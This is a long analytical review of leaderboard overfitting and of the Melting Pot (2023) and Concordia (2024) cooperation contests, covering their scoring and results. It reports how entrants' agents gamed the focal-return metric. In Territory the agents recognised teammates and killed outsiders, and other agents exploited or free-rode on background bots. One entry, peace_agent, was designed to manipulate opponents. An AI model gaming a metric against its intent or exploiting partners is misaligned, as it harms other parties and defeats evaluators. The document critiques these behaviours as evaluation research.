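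Blum and Hardt prove that, with n test examples and k submissions, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack with random answer sheets produces an error that grows with √(k/n). If submissions rise from 10 to 1,000, the error from the attack grows about tenfold, while the Ladder's bound grows by a factor of about 1.4. Blum and Hardt also show that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), so some leakage is unavoidable.

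The guarantee covers only each team's best score and assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The paper still concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement is large compared with the random variation between the two submissions' results. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's own, and the few differences among the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. That competition had shown little overfitting,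 so the experiment mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm to an ordinary contest. The evidence that it protects against abuse comes from the mathematics and the simulated attack.

The Ladder is vulnerable to attack when the test is small. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated a contest with 120 data points, about a third of which were used for the leaderboard. The data were pure noise, so no entry could predict anything. Their attack looked for submissions that improved the published score, because each improvement shows that something in the submission fits the hidden answers. After ten rounds, the attack had reduced the leaderboard's error measure to about 0.4, when an honest result would have been close to 1. The attack needs unlimited submissions, so a cap would prevent it. Their remedy is to publish an average over random resamplings of the test data instead of the actual score, which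 makes small gains harder to detect.

A cooperation contest has an even smaller test set if each scenario counts as one example. With 14 scenarios and 60 submissions, Blum and Hardt's expression comes to about 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, before any constant factor, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Running more episodes of each scenario makes the scores more precise but does not add scenarios. Organisers could still use the Ladder's rule of ignoring small improvements, but they could not rely on its proof.

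*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar rule. On its leaderboard for AI agents that work on open mathematical problems, a new entry takes first place only if it beats the current best by a minimum amount, which the organisers set for each problem. The minimum is meant to exclude trivial changes and rounding differences, not to keep a test secret.

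### Evidence from other competitions

The theory describes the worst case, and the record of real competitions is more reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scores entries publicly on one part of the test data during a competition, then ranks them on a private part at the end. Overfitting to the public part would make teams' public scores higher than their private ones.

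Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting. In most competitions scored on accuracy, the average gap between scores on the two parts of the test data was less than two percentage points in either direction, and the gaps were spread about evenly around zero. Any overfitting among the best entries typically amounted to less than one point, even though some competitions had received up to 35,000 submissions. The researchers questioned whether limiting the reuse of test data does much good, and suggested that differences between the two parts of the data might be a bigger problem.

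The exceptions Roelofs and colleagues found matter more for cooperation contests than their general result. Five of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy had large gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the data at random, and most of the others had very small test sets, such as a public set of 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A cooperation contest may similarly run thousands of episodes of only a dozen scenarios. They suggested a minimum of about 10,000 test examples, which no cooperation contest could reach by writing scenarios by hand.

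Recent evidence is more mixed. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions in which public and private scores diverged, and concludes that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. However, it highlights the competitions with the largest gaps, so it does not show how common the problem is. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one entrant's complete record in a Kaggle competition. The entry with the best private score, 0.860, scored 0.844 in public, while another model scored 0.856 in public and 0.832 in private. Selecting by public score would have discarded the best entry, although the differences are small and come from a single competition.

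A private test can also become less reliable when it is reused over several years. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems, acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. They considered that this created a real risk of overfitting, even though no outsiders had seen the tasks.

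### The AssetOpsBench challenge

The closest parallel to the Concordia Contest is a 2025 competition for language model agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) compare its public and hidden scores in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*. Like the Concordia organisers, they fixed the language model and let teams change only the code around it. The agents had to retrieve sensor data, identify possible faults and plan repairs, so the competition did not test cooperation between parties with different interests.

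The competition had a planning track and an execution track. Each team could make up to 50 submissions, which the organisers scored on 11 development scenarios. Teams never saw the questions, but they received a score and a pass or fail on six criteria for each scenario. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden scenarios.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
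| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the planning track, scores fell by an average of 11.30 points on the hidden scenarios, but teams that did well on the public scenarios tended to do well on the hidden ones too. In the execution track, the average hardly changed, but the ranking changed almost completely. The public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45, while two teams with 45.45 rose to 63.64.

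The data are too thin to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores gave no information about hidden performance. With 13 teams, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. Each scenario was worth about nine points, so the leader's fall amounts to three of the 11 scenarios. If an agent succeeds on 55% of such scenarios, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 15 points, and the difference between two of its scores a standard deviation of about 21. A change of 18 or 27 points is therefore not surprising.

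Selection may explain much of the drop in planning scores. The organisers tested each team's best public entry, and teams had submitted more often in the planning track. Choosing the best of three equally good entries, with a standard deviation of 15 points in their scores, would inflate the score by nearly 13 points on average. The hidden planning scenarios may also have been harder, and it is unclear from the data how much each effect contributed.

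The hidden questions were similar to the public ones. Patel and colleagues describe them as covering unseen classes of equipment, but the questions they list from both phases concern chillers, often the same ones. One development question asked for a summary of a chiller's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asked for the first week of that month. If rankings can change this much when the wording barely changes, they should be at least as unstable in a contest with new partners and settings.

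The final formula weighted the public score at 0.6 and the hidden score at 0.3, so the part of the test that teams had practised on counted twice as much as the part meant to check them. More than half of the registered teams also listed several user accounts, usually held by different members. A per-account submission limit would not have restrained these teams much.

### Should organisers disclose the measure?

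Organisers can keep their scenarios secret and still publish exactly how they calculate the score. Smith and colleagues argue for publishing it because entrants can only build what the organisers want if they know what that is. But entrants also learn where the score departs from what the organisers want. For example, if an agent is ranked by its own return and three of five villagers can repair the well without it, a team that knows the scoring rule has a reason to build an agent that stays at home.

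The top-ranked entry of 2023 included code for recognising background players, which shows that this risk is real. Keeping the measure secret would probably not have prevented this for long, because a team that gets a score after each submission can learn a good deal about how the organisers calculate it. Secrecy would also have favoured the teams with the most submissions and made the flaw harder for anyone else to notice.

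Publishing the measure also lets entrants check it. In the AssetOpsBench challenge, one component was supposed to count for a tenth of the total score. The organisers scored it from 0 to 1 and the other components from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped the first two places. Patel and colleagues say that an audit before the contest would have caught the error. A published worked example lets every entrant do part of that audit.

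The case for disclosing the measure is therefore stronger than the case for hiding it, as long as the scenarios stay secret and the organisers are willing to fix flaws that entrants find. Smith and colleagues have published their evaluation code and scenarios so that others can reproduce the results, which means that the organisers of any later contest will have to write new scenarios to keep them secret from entrants.

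## The Melting Pot Contest of 2023

The Melting Pot Contest was the first large trial of measuring cooperation by testing agents with unfamiliar partners in hidden scenarios. Its agents were small neural networks or hand-written programs that moved around simple grid worlds, so we can learn little from the scores about today's language models. The contest matters now mainly for what its scoring rule encouraged people to build. Trivedi and colleagues wrote in their proposal that they wanted to see how existing definitions of cooperative intelligence shape entrants' solutions.

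### Four worlds

The organisers chose four substrates from the Melting Pot suite. Agents in all four see only the part of the map around them, mostly in front, and can communicate only through their actions.

Clean Up is a seven-player game with a polluted river. Players pick apples for a reward of 1 each and can fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players and 348 berry plants in three colours. According to *Melting Pot 2.0*, an unripe berry ripens at each step with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b, where b is the number of plants of its colour. Each colour starts with 116 plants, so the chance is 0.058% per step. Replanting the whole field in one colour triples this to 0.174%. Everybody gains from agreeing on a colour, but eight players earn 2 for a red berry and the other eight earn 2 for a green one, while any other berry earns them 1. Replanting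 also takes time that a player could spend eating, so each player would like the others to do it.

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players collect tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting, and when two players meet, the tokens they hold determine how they play. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024), which describes the second-place entry, gives the payoffs. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing.

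Territory: Rooms puts nine players in a building. They claim walls by touching them or painting them with a beam, and each claimed wall gives its owner a reward at random intervals. A second beam can destroy walls and remove players for the rest of the game. When a player is removed, its walls become unclaimed again.

### How the organisers built the strangers

Trivedi and colleagues describe how they specified, trained and checked the background agents, which had to behave in a particular way with partners they had never met.

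A bot's designer began with an idea for its behavior, such as cleaning the river only if others do. Designers could see events inside the game, including who had just cleaned what, so they could reward the bot for exactly the act they wanted. Entrants' agents had a harder task because they had to learn from screen pixels and the final rewards.

For more complicated characters, the organisers used a method they call the *puppet*. They trained a neural network to pursue any of several goals on command by switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. Then they wrote a short script to pick the goal. A script for Clean Up might tell the bot to clean if at least two other players are cleaning and to eat otherwise. *Melting Pot 2.0* calls a bot with this rule a reciprocator, and one that waits for three cleaners a suspicious reciprocator. In the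 Prisoner's Dilemma, some bots cooperated until other players had defected on them one, two or three times, then always defected. For Allelopathic Harvest, the designers trained a pool of ordinary agents and kept those that tended to plant red or green.

Because the bots would also face unfamiliar agents, the organisers trained some of them alongside agents that followed the game's normal rewards and would probably resemble the entrants' agents. They then ran each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejected it if it did not do what they had trained it to do.

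This check shows that a bot behaves as its designer intended, but not that a focal agent has to cooperate to do well with that bot, which is what the contest needed. Several of the public scenarios do not require cooperation, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement for entrants, *Cooperative AI Contest*, describes the contest's settings as ones in which agents must cooperate to attain a high return. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, the focal agents visit bots that always cooperate. A visitor earns 5 from each meeting by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so the scenario rewards agents for exploiting their partners, even though the pair earns more in total when both cooperate (6 against 5). In one Clean Up scenario, the focal agents join four bots that clean regardless of what anyone else does. *Melting Pot 2.0* explains that the visitors should spend all their time eating there,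 which is also best for the group. That scenario at least tests whether an agent can tell when its help is unnecessary.

### Three phases

The organisers first planned two phases. AIcrowd's launch post, *Welcome to MeltingPot Challenge 2023*, lists a development phase until the end of October and a test phase in the first half of November. The organisers later added a period in which entrants could try their agents on hidden scenarios and still change them.

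| | Development | Practice generalisation | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 22 public | 12 hidden | 51 hidden |
| Episodes | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Score shown while teams could still make changes | Yes | Yes, for 10 days | No |
| Teams | 73 | 23 | 23 |
| Teams above the best baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

For the final evaluation, each team could enter up to three of its earlier submissions but no new work. The best of these determined the team's rank, which inflates scores slightly for the reasons given in the previous section. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers ran 80 episodes instead of the four used in the development phase, which makes the random error in a score about four and a half times smaller.

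The middle phase was the weak point. AIcrowd told entrants that their feedback would come from "a new set of validation scenarios" with the same distribution as the final test. Trivedi and colleagues report that the organisers drew those 12 scenarios, three for each substrate, from the 51 they used in the final. Teams had therefore already received feedback on almost a quarter of the final scenarios, and a team that made the maximum two submissions a day could have received it twenty times.

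These scenarios probably determined a little more than 23.5% of the final score. AIcrowd's scoring rule averages a team's results within each substrate and then averages the four substrates, so each substrate counts for a quarter however many scenarios it has. If one substrate had only six hidden scenarios, for example, teams would have practised on half of the scenarios that determined that quarter of their score. The share is exactly 23.5% only if the hidden scenarios are spread evenly over the substrates, and any other split raises it.

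It is unclear whether this changed the ranking. Teams saw scores but not the bots' code, and ten days is a short time to retrain a neural network, though long enough to adjust a set of rules. The organisers could check by ranking the teams again on the other 39 scenarios. Teams may have learned more from the 22 public scenarios, because the organisers deliberately built the hidden ones from the same classes. The organisers varied the number of focal agents, the mode and the mix of bots, but concluded afterwards that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had expected.

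### How many people took part

Trivedi and colleagues report over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, while the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024), which granted the contest $134,175, reports 672 submissions from 117 teams.

The team counts are consistent, since 117 is more than 100. Participants and submissions are different things, so the figures of 600 and 672 may both be right, but 600 participants is hard to reconcile with 117 teams. That would average more than five people per team, and AIcrowd originally allowed at most five, later raising the limit to ten. Most likely, "participants" includes people who signed up on the website but never joined an active team.

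The Foundation counts 117 teams, but Trivedi and colleagues count 73 in the development phase. Some of the 117 may have registered without submitting anything, or submitted agents that failed to run. If the 73 teams made all 672 submissions, they averaged about nine each, far fewer than a limit of two a day would have allowed. The most relevant figure for judging the results is the 23 teams that reached the final evaluation.

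### What the best entries did

Eight of those 23 teams beat the best baseline. That baseline was hard to beat in many scenarios because the baselines included an *exploiter*, an agent the organisers had trained on the test scenario itself. It was easier to beat where the exploiter had failed to learn. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports, for example, that the exploiter did no better than a random agent in the Clean Up scenario with three free-riding visitors.

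The differences between the leading teams were larger than luck alone would explain, according to the organisers' 95% confidence intervals. The organisers also discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes and averaged the rest. The order stayed the same, but the scores were much closer, so the leaders owed part of their advantage to extreme episodes.

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents. AIcrowd's contest rules let entrants design agents however they liked. The team watched its agents play and adjusted the agents' rules to fix what went wrong. Trivedi and colleagues think that this approach worked because the games were easy for a person to understand, and that trained agents might have had the advantage in more complex games.

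The report's supplement, *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, describes the rules in detail. In Clean Up, the winner's agents walk to the west wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others pick apples for the rest of the game. A cleaner switches to picking apples if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has recently seen enough other players in the water. Another rule-based team, monkey_king, used a similar line-up and assigned jobs according to how many members had arrived. With two members, one ate and the other cleaned when necessary. With four or more, one cleaned all the time, one cleaned when necessary and the rest ate.

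These line-ups got around the random draw of focal players, which was meant to favour agents that divide the work during play. The rule-based agents divided the work during play, but they relied on a meeting place known only to agents with the same code. This is effective teamwork, but it does not show that an agent can coordinate with strangers.

In Allelopathic Harvest, entrants also preferred arrangements made in advance. One of its public scenarios places four focal players who like red berries among twelve bots that plant green, and the focal players do best by accepting green. The organisers wanted agents that could notice this, but four of the five entries described in the appendix settled on a colour beforehand, usually red. One of those four teams, MeltingTeam, wrote that it would have liked its agents to follow whichever colour was dominant but ran out of time.

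### Uneven results

The top two teams did very well on some substrates and badly on others. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that these teams had probably overfitted their agents to particular substrates, but the teams also cite other causes. Qin and colleagues placed first in Clean Up and did well in Territory, but did poorly in Allelopathic Harvest. They blame the poor result on a programming mistake that swapped red and blue, which they discovered on the last day.

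The winner's weak point was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents preferred to collect red tokens, which stand for defecting, and the rules for this substrate contain no method for recognising teammates. When two of its agents met, both would usually defect and earn 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. They would also provoke the bots that retaliate after a single defection. This strategy does well against bots that always cooperate, but there were few of those.

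### Recognising and removing outsiders

Trivedi and colleagues compared the returns of each team's focal agents with those of the background agents they played with. Teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, and the problem was worse for hand-written entries than for trained ones.

Most of the teams in the appendix had worked out that it helped to treat teammates and strangers differently. In Territory, the winner's agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the claiming beam, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a stranger. Agents that met later fired the beam once to identify themselves. Because there were only eight other players to greet, they classed any player that fired more than eight times as a background bot. To recognise teammates, Qin and colleagues had their agents start by painting only the middle of the walls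 on each side. They wrote that players in this game should be "extremely aggressive".

MeltingTeam wrote that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own members and defect against everybody else. It could not find a way to recognize its members from the images, so it trained agents that always cooperate, because these earned more on average than agents that always defect. The team therefore submitted a more cooperative agent than it wanted to.

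The clearest example is the Territory episode in which two focal agents killed the only outsider and then divided the territory between them. Suppose there are 30 walls, each yielding a reward of 1 per unit of time, and the three players begin with 10 walls each. After the killing, the survivors can claim 15 each. The focal average, which determined the ranking, rises from 10 to 15. An average that also counted the outsider would stay at 10.

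A milder version appears in a Clean Up scenario where the bots start cleaning when they see a focal agent clean. The focal agents line up to recognise one another, clean just enough to get the bots started, and then eat. The appendix notes that this does not necessarily lead to an antisocial outcome, as the river stays clean and everyone has apples. However, the bots do most of the cleaning, and the score does not reflect this.

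### What the organisers' remedies would have changed

Trivedi and colleagues concluded that hand-written rules had overfitted to the focal agents' returns more than trained agents had. They thought the ranking should have used each substrate's scores separately and that the contest needed several measures of welfare. They also recommended more varied scenarios.

A ban on hand-written rules, which the organisers do not propose, would have excluded the winner, but trained agents can learn the same behaviour if their designers reward it. The team Tess-v1 used reinforcement learning and gave its agents a reward of 1 for killing another player in Territory and 0.75 for capturing a wall. Qin and colleagues combined a trained network with hand-written strategies, so a ban would also have needed a rule for mixed entries. Hand-written code is also easier for organisers to inspect. Prize winners had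 to release their code, so anyone can read how the winning agents identified strangers, whereas the same behaviour would be much harder to find in a neural network.

The top two teams would probably have lost their places if the contest had ranked teams on each substrate separately and averaged their places. Suppose a specialist scores 2.4, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1 on the four substrates, and a steadier team scores 1.1 on all of them. The specialist wins on average score, 1.15 to 1.10. But if there are twelve teams and the specialist comes first twice and last twice, its average place is 6.5, and the steadier team would easily beat it by coming third every time. With places instead of scores, a huge margin on one substrate also counts no more than a small one. However, a team could still have come first in Territory by killing outsiders.

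More varied scenarios would have made it harder to tune rules to the public bots. The winner's agents could still have recognised one another, because they checked whether a neighbour knew the routine, and no ordinary bot would, however unusual its behaviour. Organisers could have made the routine unreliable by including bots that copy their neighbours. They could also have sent focal agents into more scenarios alone. Even as visitors, focal agents often came in groups, such as three of the seven players in Clean Up or four of the sixteen in Allelopathic Harvest, so they had teammates to find.

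Whether using several measures of welfare would have helped depends on the measures chosen. The table compares five measures in three situations: the killing in the example above, a visitor defecting against a bot that always cooperates, and an agent defecting against a bot that always defects. Each entry gives two values, the first for before the killing or for cooperation, and the second for after the killing or for defection.

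| Measure | Killing an outsider | Defecting against a cooperator | Defecting against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal average (used in 2023) | 10 → 15 | 3 → 5 | 0 → 1 |
| Total of all players | 30 → 30 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 2 |
| Background average | 10 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 5 → 1 |
| Worst-off player | 10 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Product of all returns | 1,000 → 0 | 9 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

The total, which was the organisers' definition of social welfare, is unaffected by the killing, because the walls only change owners. But it falls when an agent refuses to be exploited by a defector. The background average does fall with the killing, but it also falls when an agent defends itself, so an organiser would have to limit it to scenarios with cooperative bots. The return of the worst-off player and the product of all returns give the desired result in all three situations, although neither would have detected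 the free rider at the well that needs only three people.

Recalculating the 2023 results with one of these measures would show which teams did the least harm, but not which team would have won under that measure, because the teams built their agents for the score the contest used. Under one of these measures, for example, MeltingTeam would have had no reason to look for a way to defect against strangers.

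## The Concordia Contest of 2024

Agents in the Melting Pot Contest could only move around a grid and fire beams, so they could not make offers or promises, or complain about a partner. The 2024 contest tested those abilities. In the abstract of their NeurIPS proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, the organisers asked for agents that use ordinary language to cooperate despite competing interests, differing values and misunderstandings. They kept most of the 2023 method, including the background populations, the two modes and the hidden scenarios, but replaced the grid worlds and the trained players.

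The scaffolds that entrants wrote around the language model varied widely. One, code_agent, chose whichever action scored highest on a utility function written in Python. Another, GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal, drew its prompts from Chris Voss's negotiation techniques and Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources.

A language model has processed a great deal of text about strikes and market stalls, so it can take part in a situation it has never practised. This made it easier for the organisers to change the setting between phases. But Concordia's worlds were harder to control, because a language model has to read a sentence and work out what happened, whereas in Clean Up a few lines of code determine whether a player has eaten an apple.

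### The Game Master

Players describe what they try to do, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens. It is named after the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. If a merchant writes that she sells all her apples to a customer who has not agreed to buy them, the Game Master should treat this as a failed attempt.

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), the paper that introduced Concordia, describes a Game Master made up of components, each of which tracks one thing, such as where everybody is. Before a player acts, the Game Master updates every component and sends the player the information that player is allowed to see. The location component, for example, tells players where they are but not where the others are. Components can store exact quantities in Python and describe them to the language model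 in words.

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Game Master can invent events freely, follow hard-coded rules closely, or do anything in between, so designers can choose how much to leave to the model. A contest's Game Master needs to follow the rules closely, because two agents that do the same thing should get the same result.

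Scoring combines the two approaches. The reward model that Smith and colleagues describe is a language model, but the library also has components that count goods and calculate payoffs. So in at least some substrates, the language model probably only had to establish what the players had done.

### A Haggling episode

In Haggling, two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over the price of fruit for several rounds. Smith and colleagues quote from an episode in which a submission called shuqing_bossy played Maeve Parsnipvale, who was selling apples to Linnea. An episode of this kind runs as follows:

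1. The program gives Maeve her memories, personality and social position.
2. The Game Master updates its components and sends each merchant an observation. Maeve might learn how many apples and coins she has, but not what an apple is worth to Linnea.
3. The scaffold puts questions to the language model, such as what kind of person Maeve is. It collects the answers and uses them to produce one action.
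4. Maeve speaks. She admits that the apples are a bit bruised, says that she paid two coins each for them, and asks for one and a half.
5. The Game Master records this as an event and reports it to Linnea, who offers one coin. Maeve calls that a bit low and asks for one and a quarter.
6. When the two agree, the Game Master transfers the apples and the coins, and each merchant gets a score.

Suppose that they agree on a price of 1.25 coins per apple, that an apple is worth three coins to Linnea, and that each merchant's score is their gain in coins. If Maeve really paid two coins per apple, she loses 0.75 on each one and Linnea gains 1.75. Together they gain one coin per apple, as they would at any other price. Maeve would have done better not to trade, but a measure that counts cooperators would still count both merchants.

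One could defend her by supposing that she was bluffing about what she paid, or that the apples were about to rot and she would have lost the two coins anyway. Her words do not show whether either is true, so the score depends on the costs that the scenario's designer wrote into the game.

The Game Master also has to interpret what the merchants say. In another episode, a merchant named Ivy Mossheart offers "three coins and seven pence", and if the game counts only in coins, the program has to convert the pence. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a list of the library's release notes, records several fixes to this software during the contest. In September, the developers added an option to stop the component that tracks goods from increasing their quantity. In October, they fixed a crash that occurred when an agent's action contained a colon followed by a space. On 13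 November, two days before development ended, they fixed a fault that had kept some players from seeing the outcome of certain steps, so that those players could not always tell whether their partners had cooperated.

### The five substrates

| Substrate | Situation | Abilities it is meant to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then make their choices in a series of short games | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
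| Pub Coordination | Friends choose which pub to go to, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information, using social networks |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike or earn their wage | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
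| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

The organisers wrote the labels in the last column before the contest began, so the results could not influence the labels. A later section covers how well the labels explain the scores.

Reality Show uses three classic games. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In *Chicken*, standing firm is the best reply to a player who gives way, but both players do badly if neither gives way. In the *Stag Hunt*, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. Only the Stag Hunt is cooperation-eliciting in a single round with a reliable partner. In the other two, an agent has a selfish reason to cooperate only if its partners remember what it did and respond. The organisers therefore let contestants talk before each choice and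 play many games in a row.

Pub Coordination is the mildest of the five. Smith and colleagues write that it has no explicit conflict, only a tension between being with friends and going to one's preferred pub. Much of the difficulty is in sharing information, because someone who knows that a pub has closed has to tell the others in time. The library also lets designers specify who are friends and who are rivals.

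In State Formation, an elder has to reach terms with the other village and then persuade influential people at home to accept them and do their share. Teams had less time to practise it because the developers added it to the library on 19 October, about a month into the development phase.

### Timetable and turnout

According to Smith and colleagues, the development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024. Final entries were due on 19 November. On 25 November the organisers released a version of the library with updated evaluation scripts and a new time and place for Reality Show. Because Concordia's code is public, adding material after the deadline was a simple way to keep entrants from seeing it. The organisers announced the winners at NeurIPS in December.

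The 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams submitted an agent for the final evaluation. If those 25 teams had made all the attempts, they would have averaged about 35 each, a little over half the number allowed by the limit of one a day. A similar number of teams, 23, reached the last phase of the 2023 contest, although its organisers counted about three times as many participants.

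### What the scores show

The average agent scored 0.426 on the 14 hidden scenarios, with scores rescaled so that 0 is each scenario's theoretical minimum and 1 its maximum. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario and above 0.5 in several, but much lower in most.

A score of 0.426 shows where agents' payoffs fell between the lowest and highest possible, not how often they cooperated. In the example of the well that needs all five villagers, a villager can earn from −2 to 3. If one villager always refuses, the agent can do no better than stay at home and earn 0, which is 0.4 on the rescaled range. The organisers included some uncooperative partners in the final scenarios, so part of the gap between 0.426 and 1 may have been impossible to close, even for a perfect agent.

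Smith and colleagues give a standard error of only 0.005 for the average, but this does not include uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. If the scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, another set of 14 scenarios drawn in the same way would typically move the overall average by about 0.05, ten times the reported standard error. Where a run returned a score of minus infinity, they replaced it with the scenario's minimum. If such scores came from technical failures, this counts a crash as the worst possible play.

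Comparing entries with a simple agent is more informative, because both face the same scenarios. The organisers used the *rational agent*, a ready-made agent from the Concordia library, as their baseline. They estimated how far each entry was from the baseline using a statistical model that allows for some scenarios being harder than others. Only five entries did clearly better than the baseline. Most did about as well or significantly worse.

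Luck alone would probably not put five entries significantly above the baseline. If all 25 were exactly as good as the baseline, a 95% interval would wrongly place fewer than one of them above it on average. But five is a poor result for teams that had two months to improve on a standard agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that 15 submissions beat the highest baseline. The two figures are compatible, because 15 entries ranked above the rational agent, but most of them by margins too small to rule out chance.

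The baseline may also have improved late in the contest. The release of 25 November included improvements to "a few baseline agents" and alternative versions of the rational agent. Ecosyste.ms does not list which version the organisers used for the comparison. If they used a stronger one, a team could have beaten the rational agent in October and lost to it in the final without its own agent getting worse.

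### Reading the transcripts with another model

Scores do not explain why an agent failed, so Smith and colleagues also examined what the agents had written. There was too much text to read by hand, and they gave most of the work to a language model. It performed three tasks:

- It summarised the strategy in each team's code and judged whether the agent's logged actions followed that strategy.
- It described each agent's negotiating style in three to five sentences.
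- It rated the agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency, and gave a short reason for each rating.

The most common failures were losing track of the task, acting selfishly and failing to stick to a goal. Agents often did not do what their code was meant to make them do, and they received low ratings for fairness, empathy and consistency. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these problems to the underlying language model, which sometimes produced no meaningful output. Survey responses from 20 teams support this, with entrants describing agents whose actions did not match what they had just said.

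In a strike, for example, a worker might tell the others in the evening that she will join them. In the morning, the scaffold prompts the language model for her next action. If the prompt leaves out her promise, or the model gives it little weight, she goes to work. She has broken her word without deciding to deceive anyone. The score shows the same loss as if she had planned the betrayal, so the transcripts are useful for telling the two cases apart.

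The judging model needs as much scrutiny as the agents. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with human readers, and the sample summaries they print are generous. The model described Maeve's sale as "a pragmatic agreement" without mentioning that she had claimed to be selling below cost. It credited Ivy with strong interpersonal skills, although she failed to reach a deal. Polite language seems to have strongly influenced both summaries, and language models are polite by default.

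Higher trait ratings correlated with higher returns, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that cooperative behaviour paid off. But the logs may reveal how an episode ended, and a judge model that can see a successful deal may give higher ratings to the behaviour that led to it. Hiding the outcomes from the judge would remove this problem. Having people rate a sample of the same logs would show how far the judge's ratings can be trusted.

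Some entrants did not set out to cooperate. The creators of peace_agent described it as manipulating its opponents' reasoning in a "zero-sum competitive environment". The organisers had told entrants that the environments rewarded mutual gains, so the team either did not believe this or thought that manipulation would work better.

### Why did scores fall in the final?

The first limitation Smith and colleagues list is the fall in scores between the two phases, which several participants reported. If overfitting caused the fall, the low final scores do not necessarily reflect a limit on how well language models can cooperate.

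The evidence for the drop itself is thin. It comes from participants' reports, and teams whose scores rose had less reason to mention it. Teams also said the leaderboard was so volatile that several tried to make their agents consistent instead of chasing a high score. A team that remembers its best score on a volatile leaderboard will expect too high a score in the final.

If the drop was real and widespread, either overfitting or harder scenarios would explain it. A weak language model alone would not, because it should lower the scores in both phases. It could contribute if the final scenarios demanded more of it, for example by requiring agents to recognise a partner who was exploiting them. Another possibility is that the evaluation model changed. In the survey, some teams complained that the organisers had changed it during the contest, which upset their earlier comparisons. The library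 was changing too, and the notes for a release on 8 October warned that many agents might behave differently because the developers had altered a component that retrieves memories.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Entrants' agents fall much further than agents that nobody tuned to the public scenarios | Run the entries and the rational agent on both sets of scenarios |
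| Harder scenarios | The rational agent falls about as far as the entries, mostly where partners are uncooperative | The same runs, with results for each type of partner |
| Weak model | The same scaffolds do much better with a stronger model, especially in the final scenarios | Keep the scaffolds and change the model |
| Changes during the contest | An agent scores differently on the same public scenarios under the old and new versions | Run old submissions again with the final model and code |

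For example, suppose an entry falls from 0.60 to 0.42 while the rational agent falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The rational agent's drop of 0.10 is an estimate of how much harder the final scenarios were. The remaining 0.08 of the entry's drop could come from overfitting or from a lucky score in development. Rerunning the entry many times on the public scenarios would measure how much was luck.

The comparison works only if the new scenarios are equally hard for tuned and untuned agents. An uncooperative partner might harm an agent built to trust people more than it harms the rational agent, and this would look like overfitting. Hidden scenarios of the same kind as the public ones would help distinguish the two, because an overfitted agent should do worse on those too.

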